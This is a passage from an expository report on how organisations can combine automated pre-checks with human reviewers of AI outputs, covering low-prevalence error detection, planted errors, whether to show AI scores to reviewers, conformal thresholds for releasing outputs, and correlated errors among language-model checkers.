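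Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at letters resembling the target the researchers planted most often, but did not look at more letters before giving up. In another experiment, the students had two kinds of target to find but the researchers planted only one kind, and the students got no better at detecting the other.

A company that wants to use planted errors therefore needs to know which errors its pre-check misses. If it plants invoices with wrong totals, which the pre-check would catch anyway, its reviewers may get better at finding wrong totals but not at finding an invoice that has the right total and belongs to another client. The company should draw its planted errors from the mistakes that auditors find in released outputs, and update them as those mistakes change.

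Planting errors can also take a lot of time. At one planted error for every three real items, the lawyer with 865 unflagged figures would have to check 288 more figures, which would take nearly 10 hours at two minutes each. If detection rose by the same 7.6 percentage points, the lawyer would catch less than one extra error out of 10. The gain may be larger where errors are rarer than they were in the experiment, and a company could plant fewer errors. Airports save some of this time by putting the false threat into a bag that the screener has to inspect anyway.

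Other tests are less encouraging. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. But according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that detection was no better with planted cases than with a second person screening the images. Planting could still be the better choice if it takes less time than a second reading.

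### Feedback, accountability and hidden verdicts

Feedback can strengthen the low-prevalence effect or reverse it. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people heard after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In one mammography task that they describe, researchers reversed the effect by giving people exaggerated reports of their misses after each block of images, and people became too ready to report a cancer. Exaggerated feedback would be hard to keep up at work, because reviewers would eventually learn that it was false. Honest reports of the errors they missed would be safer but may have less effect.

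Individual accountability has better support, at least when people share the work. The pairs monitored less than people working alone, except when they expected individual feedback. An organisation can do something similar by recording who re-checked each output and telling each reviewer which errors an audit later found in their work. Rewards may help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although target prevalence affected performance more than the rewards did.

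Making people slow down does not seem to help them find more errors. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they had not looked at. The students in the circuit-board experiment spent as much time as the people who did better. A company that sets a minimum reading time for each output may therefore get slower re-checks that find no more errors.

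Another option is to hide the pre-check's verdict until the person has judged the output. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, two people who couldn't see each other's marks together found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 65% expected from two people working independently. Neither person slackened. But when second inspectors saw marks, the pair's combined score was 67% in the last part of the session, so hiding the marks had no obvious advantage.

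*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) describes a randomised trial with nurses in simulated medication rounds. Independent double-checking took about 5 minutes longer per set of medicines than a single check. It helped experienced nurses find more errors, but not nurses early in their careers.

A reviewer who can't see the pre-check's verdict also can't use it to decide which outputs to read quickly. In the contract example, the lawyer would have to spend the full two minutes on each of the 1,000 figures, and then more time on the ones where the pre-check disagreed. A company could limit this extra time by hiding the verdict only for a random sample. If reviewers find more errors in unflagged outputs when the verdict is hidden than when it is shown, seeing the verdict is making them less careful.

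## Is it better to let the check decide or to show its result to the reviewer?

An organisation can show a pre-check's verdict to its reviewers, hide it from them, or let the software settle some cases alone and send the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compares these options in a fact-checking experiment. A version published in August 2026 extends the analysis to a newer model.

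Participants judged whether short statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% were true. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true, without internet access. The researchers adjusted these scores to match how often the statements were true, so that, for example, about 70% of those with a score of 0.7 were true. They told participants that they could take the scores at face value. Participants could also search the web. For each correct verdict, they earned 35 cents and a better chance of winning $20.

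### When following the AI beats judging for yourself

The analysis rests on one curve, V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see an AI score of x. The alternative is to follow the AI, calling a statement true if x is above 0.5 and false if it is below. That verdict is correct with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

At a score of 0.81, always following the AI gives 81 correct verdicts in 100. People who saw that score got 79 right. They could look things up, so they sometimes overruled the AI correctly, but they must have overruled it wrongly slightly more often. At a score of 0.5, following the AI gives only 50 correct verdicts in 100, while people got 62 right.

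| AI score (x) | People who saw the score, V(x) | Following the AI, max(x, 1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

People were more accurate than the AI when its score was between 0.33 and 0.69, and less accurate outside that range. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73.5% for people and 73.3% for the AI, so comparing only the averages would have hidden this difference. An organisation would get the most correct verdicts by letting the AI decide when its score is near 0 or 1 and asking people about the rest.

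This rule allows the release of a figure with a 30% chance of being wrong, which a law firm would not accept. The limits are so loose because the participants, ordinary Americans who spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement, did no better than the check at those scores. More accurate reviewers would change the answer. In the contract example, a lawyer who catches 90% of errors and never spoils a correct figure would leave 99.9% of the figures the check passed right, compared with 98.8% if nobody looked. If only accuracy mattered, the lawyer should keep checking everything. The reason to release figures automatically is to save time.

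The experiment also treats calling a false statement true and calling a true one false as equally bad, so it reports one accuracy figure rather than separate rates of missed errors and false alarms. An organisation more concerned about missed errors would need to give them more weight before setting its own limits.

### Five ways to divide the work

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while they could see the AI's score. From these judgments the researchers got the curve, which they used to predict which designs would work best. In the second stage, they tested five designs on 2,000 new people, who judged eight statements under each design. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the software decides as zero.

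| Design | Share the software decides | Correct verdicts | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides clear cases, people see its score on the rest | 55% | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| Software decides clear cases, people see no individual score on the rest | about 67% | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 0% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| People decide everything and see the exact score | 0% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
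| People decide everything and see no individual score | 0% | 68.9% | 48.3 |

(The 67% is an estimate from the study's published averages. The three signals work like a traffic light, for likely false, uncertain and likely true.)

When people decided everything, showing them the score cut their time by 8%. Letting the software decide the clear cases cut it by 59% to 67% and also increased the number of correct verdicts. For 1,000 statements, people who saw every score would work for 12.4 hours and get 723 right, while the software alone would get 733 right with no human time.

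Human reviewers still helped with the uncertain cases. Seeing the score on those cases, they raised the total number of correct verdicts from 733 to 749 in 5.6 hours. That is about 21 minutes for each additional correct verdict, which an organisation may or may not consider worth the time.

Showing reviewers the score added almost nothing. The total without it was 747, and the difference of two could easily be chance. The curve is nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so learning that a statement scored 0.45 rather than 0.60 hardly helps a reviewer judge it correctly. An organisation that sends only uncertain outputs to people may not need to display the scores.

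If people have to decide every case, showing them the score is worthwhile, because it raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points and saved a little time. Showing the score as a traffic light worked just as well as showing the exact number.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that software combining each person's own estimate with the AI's score in the best possible way would give 75.3% correct verdicts. That is about the same as the best design in the table, so collecting a person's opinion on every statement would be a lot of work for almost no gain.

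All these predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer chose the cases. This held up fairly well, as predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of the result for every design. The largest error was for people who saw no individual score. They did better than predicted, probably because statements with clear scores were also a little easier for people. But human and AI judgements were only weakly correlated, and the assumption would fail if the human and AI checkers shared more blind spots.

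Reviewers who start to receive only flagged outputs also need to know how often those are wrong. Suppose the software marked every statement scoring above 0.58 as true and sent people the rest. The study predicts that people would get 65.3% right if they knew the share of true statements among the rest, but 61.2% if they went on judging as they had with the full mix.

### Less effort, but too little weight

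People searched less when the score was close to 0 or 1. At a score of 1, they spent about 40% less time than at 0.5. Compared with people who saw no score, they spent about 7 seconds less on statements scored above 0.75 and 4 seconds less on those below 0.25, but only 1 second less on those in between. This was a sensible way to divide their effort, and it did little harm to the quality of their own findings.

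The fact-checkers had formed their own opinions and then gave the score too little weight. In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, people who followed a robot missed defects it had not marked. Agarwal and colleagues attribute nearly all of the fact-checkers' problem to overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for removing distrust of the AI.

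Professionals may err for a different reason. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, radiologists also gave AI too little weight, but they did so because they distrusted it, not because they overrated themselves. Training reviewers to doubt their own hunches might therefore help only amateurs.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked ten claims with AI advice and were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

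Exaggerating the scores, for example by showing 1 whenever the real score is at least 0.75, would improve accuracy only until reviewers adjusted. If people decided every case and kept taking the scores at face value, an estimated 74.7% of their verdicts would be correct, compared with 73.5% with honest scores. But participants saw the right answer after each statement, and reviewers who learn from such feedback would eventually notice the exaggeration. Once they had adjusted, accuracy would be 73.3%. These are calculations, since nobody tested exaggerated scores on people.

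### A projection for a newer model

Agarwal and colleagues then asked how the best division of work would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They ran it with web access on 5,000 of the statements, and it got 86.4% right. They combined its scores with the 2024 curve to project what people would add, but no participant judged a statement with Sol's help.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol (projected) |
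|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see every score and decide everything | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Software decides clear cases, people the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share that people decide in the last design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

(The GPT-4o figures are estimates for the same 5,000 statements, so they differ slightly from the experiment's results.)

With GPT-4o, having people decide every statement with the score in view is slightly better than letting the check decide alone. With Sol, it would add 34 wrong verdicts and about 12 hours of work per 1,000 statements. Having people decide only the 139 statements where the check is uncertain would take less than two hours and correct three or four verdicts. The improvement on each statement would be small because most of the 139 have scores near the edge of the range where people do better than the check.

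The projection assumes that people would react to a score of 0.8 from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. It also assumes that the statements Sol can't settle are no harder for people than the ones GPT-4o couldn't settle. The second assumption is doubtful because Sol had already searched the web, as the participants did. If those statements are harder, people would add even less than projected.

The accuracy figures for Sol are probably too low. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share holds for the rest, Sol's real error rate is about 5% rather than 14%, though 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

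### Highlights for translators

The fact-checkers saw a score for a whole statement. A flag inside a longer text can also show where to look, which might save time even if a person still reads everything. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch.

Twelve translators in each language, split into four groups of only three, worked on the same medical abstracts and social media posts. The first group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights from a model trained to find translation errors, and the third saw highlights on the words that the translation model had been least certain about. The fourth saw highlights on passages that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, which is about as good as highlights could get.

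No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster, not even highlights based on human corrections. The kind of text mattered more than the kind of highlight. Two-thirds of the translators who saw highlights were slower with them on medical abstracts, some taking twice as long as they later did without them. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check highlighted technical terms in medical texts but can quickly fix awkward phrases in posts. The comparison is rough because the later texts were different and few.

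Highlights did help with serious errors. The researchers planted 13, such as swapped numbers and a deleted "no". Translators corrected 44% of them without highlights and 60% to 63% with them. But even though the highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages, translators who saw them left 40% uncorrected. One planted error made the translation of an abstract report significant differences between groups of patients when the original reported none. Only two of the six translators with these highlights fixed it.

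Many of the software's highlights were false alarms. Translators left 72% to 80% of the highlighted text unchanged. These figures somewhat overstate the rate of false alarms, because the software marked whole words even where only an ending was wrong. Still, one translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes".

Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the translators' changes were outside the text that the software had highlighted, so a translator could not safely read only the highlighted parts. This is probably the main reason the highlights didn't save time overall, since translators had to check them and still read the rest.

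It is less clear whether the finished translations were better. Other professionals marked the errors left in a sample of 148 passages. The Italian translators left an average of 19 major errors without highlights, 28 or 42 with the software's highlights, and 6 with highlights based on human corrections. The Dutch translators left 24 without highlights, 30 or 18 with the software's, and 32 with those based on human corrections. Each group had three people, so these differences may come from the translators rather than the highlights.

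### Wavy lines under words

Spelling and grammar checkers are a familiar kind of flag. Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues (2005), in *Does spell-checking software need a warning label?*, asked 65 American students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, some with the checker on and some with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake. The researchers compared students with high and low verbal scores on university admission tests.

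With the checker on, both the weaker and the stronger students did better on the errors it flagged. The weaker students improved more and caught up with the stronger ones.

Both groups did far worse on the false alarms, following the wrong advice and spoiling correct text. The stronger students were just as likely to do this. These mistakes are worse than the wasted minutes in the contract example, where the lawyer recognised every false alarm. A reviewer who accepts a wrong flag turns a correct output into an error, so a pre-check with many false alarms could add more errors than it removes.

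The stronger students left in nearly twice as many of the errors that the checker missed when they used it as when they worked without it. Using it also erased their advantage over the weaker students in finding these errors. Galletta and colleagues think the stronger students relied on the software to find errors for them.

The translation experiment shows no such loss, though one could easily have gone undetected. The trained model failed to highlight three planted errors in either language, and translators who saw its highlights corrected those errors about as often as translators who saw none. Someone correcting a translation has to compare every sentence with the original anyway, while a student can skim a letter for wavy lines.

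The checker got two-thirds of the test items in the letter wrong, a much higher share than it would in ordinary writing. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that among the 33 undergraduates, those with higher scores made 5 errors on average without the software and 16 with it. Those averages apply to this letter and don't measure the effect of spell-checkers in general. The separate results for each kind of error are more useful, since an organisation can combine them with its own software's error rates. The experiment counted errors but did not report time.

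### When a flag saves time

A flag can save time by doing part of the job. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), two groups who annotated videos starting from an AI's marks were faster than people who annotated by hand. They also found more of what they were looking for, did better on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, and outperformed the AI working alone. An annotator's job is to add marks, so each correct mark from the AI leaves the annotator with less to do. Similarly, a spell-checker that offers the right word saves the writer from typing it. But a highlight on a doubtful medical term still leaves the translator to do all the checking.

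The other way to save time is for the reviewer to spend less time on unflagged items. In the contract example, each of the 135 flagged figures takes 2 minutes longer than usual, so to break even the lawyer has to save at least 19 seconds on each of the 865 unflagged figures, which normally take 2 minutes each. If the pre-check raised three times as many false alarms, the lawyer would have to save 58 seconds on each unflagged figure, nearly half the normal time. Reading faster may also let errors through. If the lawyer missed twice as many errors among the unflagged figures, as the stronger students did, that would be 2 of the 10 errors there instead of 1.

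A flag that only redirects attention can still be useful, even if it doesn't shorten the work. The translators corrected more of the planted errors without being consistently slower. In the German breast-screening study, the alerts came after the radiologist had formed a judgement and took up time only when the software disagreed with it.

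## How well can software tell which AI outputs need a person?

The usual way for an organisation to decide which AI outputs need a person is selective prediction. Software scores each output, releases those above a threshold and leaves the rest to people. How much human checking this saves depends on how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones, and on how sure the organisation needs to be about the outputs it releases.

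### Releasing the safest outputs first

Suppose the pre-check gives each of the 1,000 contract figures a score instead of just flagging some of them. The lawyer releases the highest-scoring figures first and works down the list. (The numbers are invented, but they match the earlier example at 865 figures.)

| Figures released | Wrong among them | Error rate so far | Error rate among those just added |
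|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 865 | 10 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 950 | 27 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 46% |

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses the standard terms "coverage" for the share of outputs released and "selective risk" for the error rate among them. With a useful score, the error rate starts low and rises as more figures are released, while a worthless score would keep it at about 5% throughout.

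A pass-or-fail check would leave out the information in the last column. The 865 figures have an average error rate below the 1.7% break-even rate from the earlier example with 10-minute checks. But 2.3% of the 265 lowest-scoring figures among them are wrong, so the lawyer should still check those.

Even a score that ranked the figures perfectly would leave some for the lawyer to check. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) explains that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and the limit on errors among released outputs is α, people must check at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs. That minimum applies when every output held back is wrong. With 5% of figures wrong and a 1% limit, the lawyer would have to check at least 41 of the 1,000. The score in the table would need to hold back between 135 and 400, so most of the lawyer's work comes from imperfect ranking.

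A confidence score can help identify which outputs need a person even if it isn't an accurate probability. Kotte tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 on eight datasets. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, so an organisation can't read such a score as the chance that an answer is right. But if right answers tend to get 99% and wrong ones 95%, a threshold of 97% still separates most of them. People have to check outputs to find that threshold.

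### Setting the threshold

Suppose a company wants fewer than 1% of its released outputs to be wrong. It could proceed as follows.

1. Label a sample. Reviewers fully check 800 randomly chosen outputs, without seeing the scores, and record which are wrong.
2. Choose a threshold. The company looks at 300 of the labelled outputs and picks a score, say 90, above which it finds no errors.
3. Bound the error rate. Of the other 500 labelled outputs, 300 score above 90, and all 300 are right. By the 3/k rule for clean audits, the true error rate among such outputs is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The exact bound is 0.99%, so the threshold just passes.
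4. Test on new cases. The company starts releasing outputs that score above 90 and keeps checking an audit sample of them.

One error among the 300 would have raised the bound to 1.6%, and the threshold would have failed. With one error, the company would need 473 labelled outputs above the threshold to show that the error rate is below 1%.

The choice of formula also matters. The 0.99% comes from the exact binomial bound, which suits outputs that are either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that Kotte also tested, gives 7.8% for the same 300 clean outputs. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, with limits from 5% to 20%, Kotte could approve a threshold in 51 using Hoeffding's bound and in 80 using the best method. In most of the rest, the models made too many errors for any formula to help much.

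### Trying several thresholds

The company used separate outputs to choose the threshold and to test it. If it had tried thresholds on the same 500 outputs until one passed, the 95% would not hold.

A threshold with a true error rate just above 1% has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tested 20 such thresholds, each on a fresh sample, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 64%. Thresholds tested on the same sample share many of their outputs, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

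*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a separate hypothesis and offers several corrections. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% equally among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.25%, which takes 597 clean outputs instead of 299.

Fixed-sequence testing needs less data. The company tests the strictest threshold first, at the full 5% level, then moves down one threshold at a time until one fails. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The company has to fix the order before it looks at the labelled outputs, and the first threshold has to be low enough that plenty of them score above it. If only 100 do, then even finding no errors gives an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, so the first test fails and no outputs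 are released.

Conformal risk control takes a different approach. It picks the loosest threshold at which

(errors released in the labelled sample + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the size of the whole labelled sample. With 1,000 labelled outputs and a 1% limit, up to 9 can be both released and wrong. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next output is wrong. This keeps the average within the limit over many repetitions of the procedure, whereas Learn then Test gives 95% confidence in the particular threshold the company has chosen.

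The 1% here is a share of all outputs, including those that people check. If the company releases 6,000 of 10,000 outputs and 100 of those released are wrong, it meets a 1% limit on the total, but 1.7% of the released outputs are wrong. It can't simply use the error rate among released outputs in the formula instead, because the method works only if a stricter threshold never raises the measured rate. If one of four released outputs is wrong, the rate is 25%, and a stricter threshold that holds back two of the correct ones raises it to 50%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, includes a proof that the guarantee can fail almost completely in such cases.

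Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to the error rate among released outputs by adding a safety margin of

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K/(n + 1).

K is the number of places the chosen threshold can move in the ranking when one labelled output is removed, averaged over samples. With 1,000 labelled outputs and a K of 1, the margin is 0.2 percentage points. With a K of 5, it is 1 point, which uses up the entire 1% limit. K tends to be small when the score ranks outputs well, so using a score that ranks them poorly makes it harder to prove that the limit is met, as well as releasing more errors.

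### When new outputs are different

All these guarantees depend on new outputs resembling the labelled ones. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another on which the models made more errors than the limit allowed. Errors among the released answers exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer, based on whether it was right, did not bring any of the 14 within the limit, although a similar adjustment did help when the data changed gradually.

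Kotte also tried a monitor that receives the true answer to every case. It correctly approved none of the 16 transfers. But somebody has to supply those answers, which is the work the threshold was supposed to save. Auditing a sample takes less work but detects a change later.

The average error rate can also stay within its limit while one group of contracts has a much higher rate. If one contract in ten is in German, and 10% of the figures released from German contracts are wrong while all the others are correct, the overall error rate could still be about 1%. The company would have to label enough German contracts to test them separately.

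### Six kinds of document work

Ahuja tested how well language models' own confidence sorts their outputs on the kinds of tasks regulated financial firms do every day. The July 2026 study covered six workflows: extracting set fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling account balances, classifying clients under EU rules, summarising long filings and comparing terms across several filings.

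Four models did each task in three set-ups. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each answer. In the third, it did all of this, then re-read its output against the source and corrected it. There were 72 configurations, each run three times, with 5,093 scored elements in total.

In 57 of the 72, the model got a whole case right in a single run, which is about as much as a sales demonstration shows. Only 32 met Ahuja's stricter standard. This required at least 99% accuracy, the same answers on every run, citations that exist in the source, and confidence with a ranking accuracy of at least 70%. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. (The technical name is AUROC.)

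| | Plain | Citations and confidence | Plus self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements correct | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Ranking accuracy | none | 63% | 65% |
| Review burden, threshold set in advance | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Review burden, threshold set with hindsight | 38% | 40% | 47% |
| Configurations within the 1% error limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time taken by the model | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |

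To estimate the burden, Ahuja set each threshold on half of the cases and applied it to the other half. The hindsight figures come from choosing the threshold after seeing all the errors, which nobody can do in practice. Ahuja's warning that hindsight understates the burden by a factor of about 2.7 applies only to the plain set-up, where the true figure is 100%. With citations and confidence, hindsight understates it much less, giving 40% instead of 49%.

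With self-verification, the practical burden is lower than the hindsight burden, even though the hindsight burden should be the minimum that keeps errors within the limit. Some thresholds probably let too many outputs through unchecked, so part of the apparent saving comes from errors that people should have caught. Ahuja's abstract describes self-verification as the only set-up that broke the limit, but the counts show three failures without it and four with it. A difference of one in 20 is too small to show which is safer.

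The failures are unsurprising given how small the samples are. A configuration has about 71 scored elements on average, so a threshold is set using half of them, or about 35. Even if all 35 were right, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. When the threshold is tested on the other half, a single released error among 35 elements already puts the error rate above 1%. With so few configurations, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, compared with the observed 3 in 20.

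Without confidence scores, the plain set-up had a 100% burden even for the set fields, which every model extracted correctly in every run. A firm could avoid checking every extraction by auditing enough of them to show that fewer than 1% are wrong and then releasing them all. It could also get a score from another source, such as a rule or a second model.

Ahuja is a single independent researcher who set the pass marks from personal experience. Four of the six workflows used artificial documents, which are cleaner than real ones. Ranking accuracy was only 52% on the real filings used for summaries, so confidence was almost useless for them. No people took part, and the burden is a share of elements, not of hours. Others can repeat the work because the code and data are public. The 49% figure is a good reason for a firm to run its own test, but it isn't a forecast of what the firm will find.

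### Extracted study data

In *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues report a smaller saving from similar work. In a systematic review, reviewers gather every study on a medical question and copy facts from each into a form. Here, a language model filled in the form, and the team's software then accepted each value, sent it to a person, or hid it so that the person would enter it from scratch.

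The software set a separate confidence threshold for each type of field, aiming for 95% accuracy. It accepted 116 of 272 new fields, and five of those 116 were wrong (95.7% accuracy). Nowak and colleagues estimate that this took 33.2% less effort than checking every field. They did not time any reviewers. They assumed that checking a correct value takes a quarter as much work as manual entry, and that checking a wrong one takes 1.25 times as much.

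The software accepted 43% of fields but saved only 33% of the effort because it left most of the wrong values to people, and a wrong value takes people five times as long to handle as a right one. The published averages imply that 33 of the 272 values were wrong and that people handled 28 of them.

The five accepted errors also make the saving look bigger, because 6.25 of the 33.5 units of effort saved came from not correcting them. If they had been corrected, the saving would have been 27%. The test doesn't prove that the software meets its target either, since five errors in 116 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

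### AI-written proofs

Experts who judge AI-written solutions to hard mathematical problems face a different difficulty, because nearly all the solutions may be wrong. Nie and Ye's verifier, OSVerify, uses one language model to look for errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts. A second step checks each suspected error several times to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Judging a specific objection seems easier for a model than judging a whole proof. On one set of research problems, ranking accuracy was 90% for objections and 68% for whole solutions, although another language model supplied the reference answers for the objections.

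The 46% reduction in invalid solutions is relative to a voting method, in which a model judges each solution 16 times. Both methods could discard up to 5% of the valid solutions. On Putnam competition problems, voting let through 62% of invalid solutions and OSVerify let through 30%. How much less experts have to read depends on the share of solutions that are valid. In the test set nearly half were valid, so experts would have read only about 22% fewer solutions in total. If 10 in 1,000 were valid, experts would read about 300 solutions with OSVerify, instead of 620 with voting, to find nine or ten valid ones.

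Nie and Ye chose the thresholds for these results on the same solutions they tested. They also ran a fairer check on the Putnam problems, setting the threshold on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. The voting method had no usable threshold because too many valid solutions had received the maximum number of votes against them. It therefore saved no work in this check, although it had seemed to when the threshold was chosen on the test solutions.

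### Comments on scientific papers

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a third kind of output, reviewers' comments on scientific papers. For example, a comment may wrongly claim that a paper lacks a comparison. PremiseCheck uses a language model to rewrite each comment as a few plain claims and a much cheaper model to test each claim against the paper. The comment gets the score of its weakest claim.

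On reviews of language-technology papers, PremiseCheck's ranking accuracy was about 63%, the same as when GPT-5.5 read the paper for every comment, and its computing cost was between a quarter and a half as much. This saves money on models but doesn't reduce the time people spend checking.

A ranking accuracy of 63% is too low for automatic release. About 4.8% of these comments contained a factual error. If the scores of right and wrong comments follow bell curves of equal width, an editor who accepts errors in at most 1% of released comments could release fewer than 1 comment in 500. The editor could release about 23% of comments at a ranking accuracy of 75%, and about 76% at a ranking accuracy of 90%.

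The same score can still help an editor who has no time to check everything. Among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection, so roughly one in seven to ten of those comments contained an error. GPT-5.5 ranked comments about as accurately overall, but errors in its top 5% were little more common than in a random selection. In a simulation in which PremiseCheck scored each review as a whole, an editor who read the three most suspicious comments on each paper would have found an error in 40% of the papers that had one. Reading those comments adds human work, since nobody was checking them before.

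### Why the savings differ

| | Reported saving | Compared with | Errors or losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja, citations and confidence | 51% fewer elements to check | Checking everything | 1% limit broken in 3 of 20 configurations |
| Nowak and colleagues | 33% less estimated effort | Checking every field | 4.3% of accepted values wrong |
| Nie and Ye | 46% fewer invalid solutions to read | Voting by the same model | Up to 5% of valid solutions discarded |
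| Song and colleagues | 49% to 75% lower computing cost | GPT-5.5 reading the paper each time | Ranking too weak for release |

Only the first two rows show a reduction in human checking compared with checking everything. One counts items and the other estimates effort. Nie and Ye's saving would look larger compared with using no pre-check. On the Putnam problems, OSVerify removed 70% of the invalid solutions.

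Nowak and colleagues limit how many wrong values reach readers of the medical review, whereas Nie and Ye limit how many good solutions are filtered out before an expert sees them. Experts still read every solution that passes Nie and Ye's filter. A firm that copied OSVerify's threshold to release outputs automatically would have no control over how many of them were wrong.

Better ranking could reduce human checking more than a looser error limit would. In the medical study, about 12% of values were wrong. By Kotte's formula, people would have needed to check only 7.5% of the fields to meet the 5% error limit if the score had ranked them perfectly, but with the actual score they needed to check 57%.

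### Errors that models share

Many pre-checks use one language model to check another, which works only if the second model detects the first one's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers.

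Suppose a second model answers each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. If it is also wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, it will fail to flag 30% of the first model's errors, compared with 17% if their wrong answers matched only by chance.

Choosing a model from another company offers limited help. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than other pairs in this dataset, and about 7 points more often in a second one with 349 models. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become harder for another model to catch.

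Newer studies have similar findings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts for 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If two checkers' misses were this strongly correlated, a second check in the earlier example would leave 16% of errors instead of 4%, though a bad forecast isn't quite the same as a missed error.

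In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Disagreement between models can be a good sign that an answer needs review, even where majority voting fails. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so all 15 can have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. The majority was wrong on 15.7%. If a firm released only unanimous answers, at least about nine in ten of the majority's errors would go to a person. But one weak model can force a review of almost any question, and the published figures don't include how many answers were unanimous.

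Shared errors also distort a model's judgement of other models. Kim and colleagues used the strongest model from each company as a judge and counted an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. Judges often overrated models from their own company the most. Shared mistakes can therefore lead a judge to favour outputs like its own, but this doesn't show that judges prefer their own style of writing.

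The same problem can make a threshold unreliable. If a language model labels the calibration sample, it may mark its own kind of error as correct, and the 300 clean outputs are then much weaker evidence than they seem. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pair of model and judge against known answers. Human labels need checking too. In one set of mathematical solutions labelled by PhD-level experts, Nie and Ye found that 5 of the 42 marked valid were wrong.

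### Exact checks of the wrong thing

An exact check follows fixed rules, so it doesn't share the judgement of the AI it checks, but the rules may not test what people care about. Ahuja's self-verification set-up raised the share of citations that exist in the source from 93.3% to 95.2%, but the share of correct answers stayed at 94.8%.

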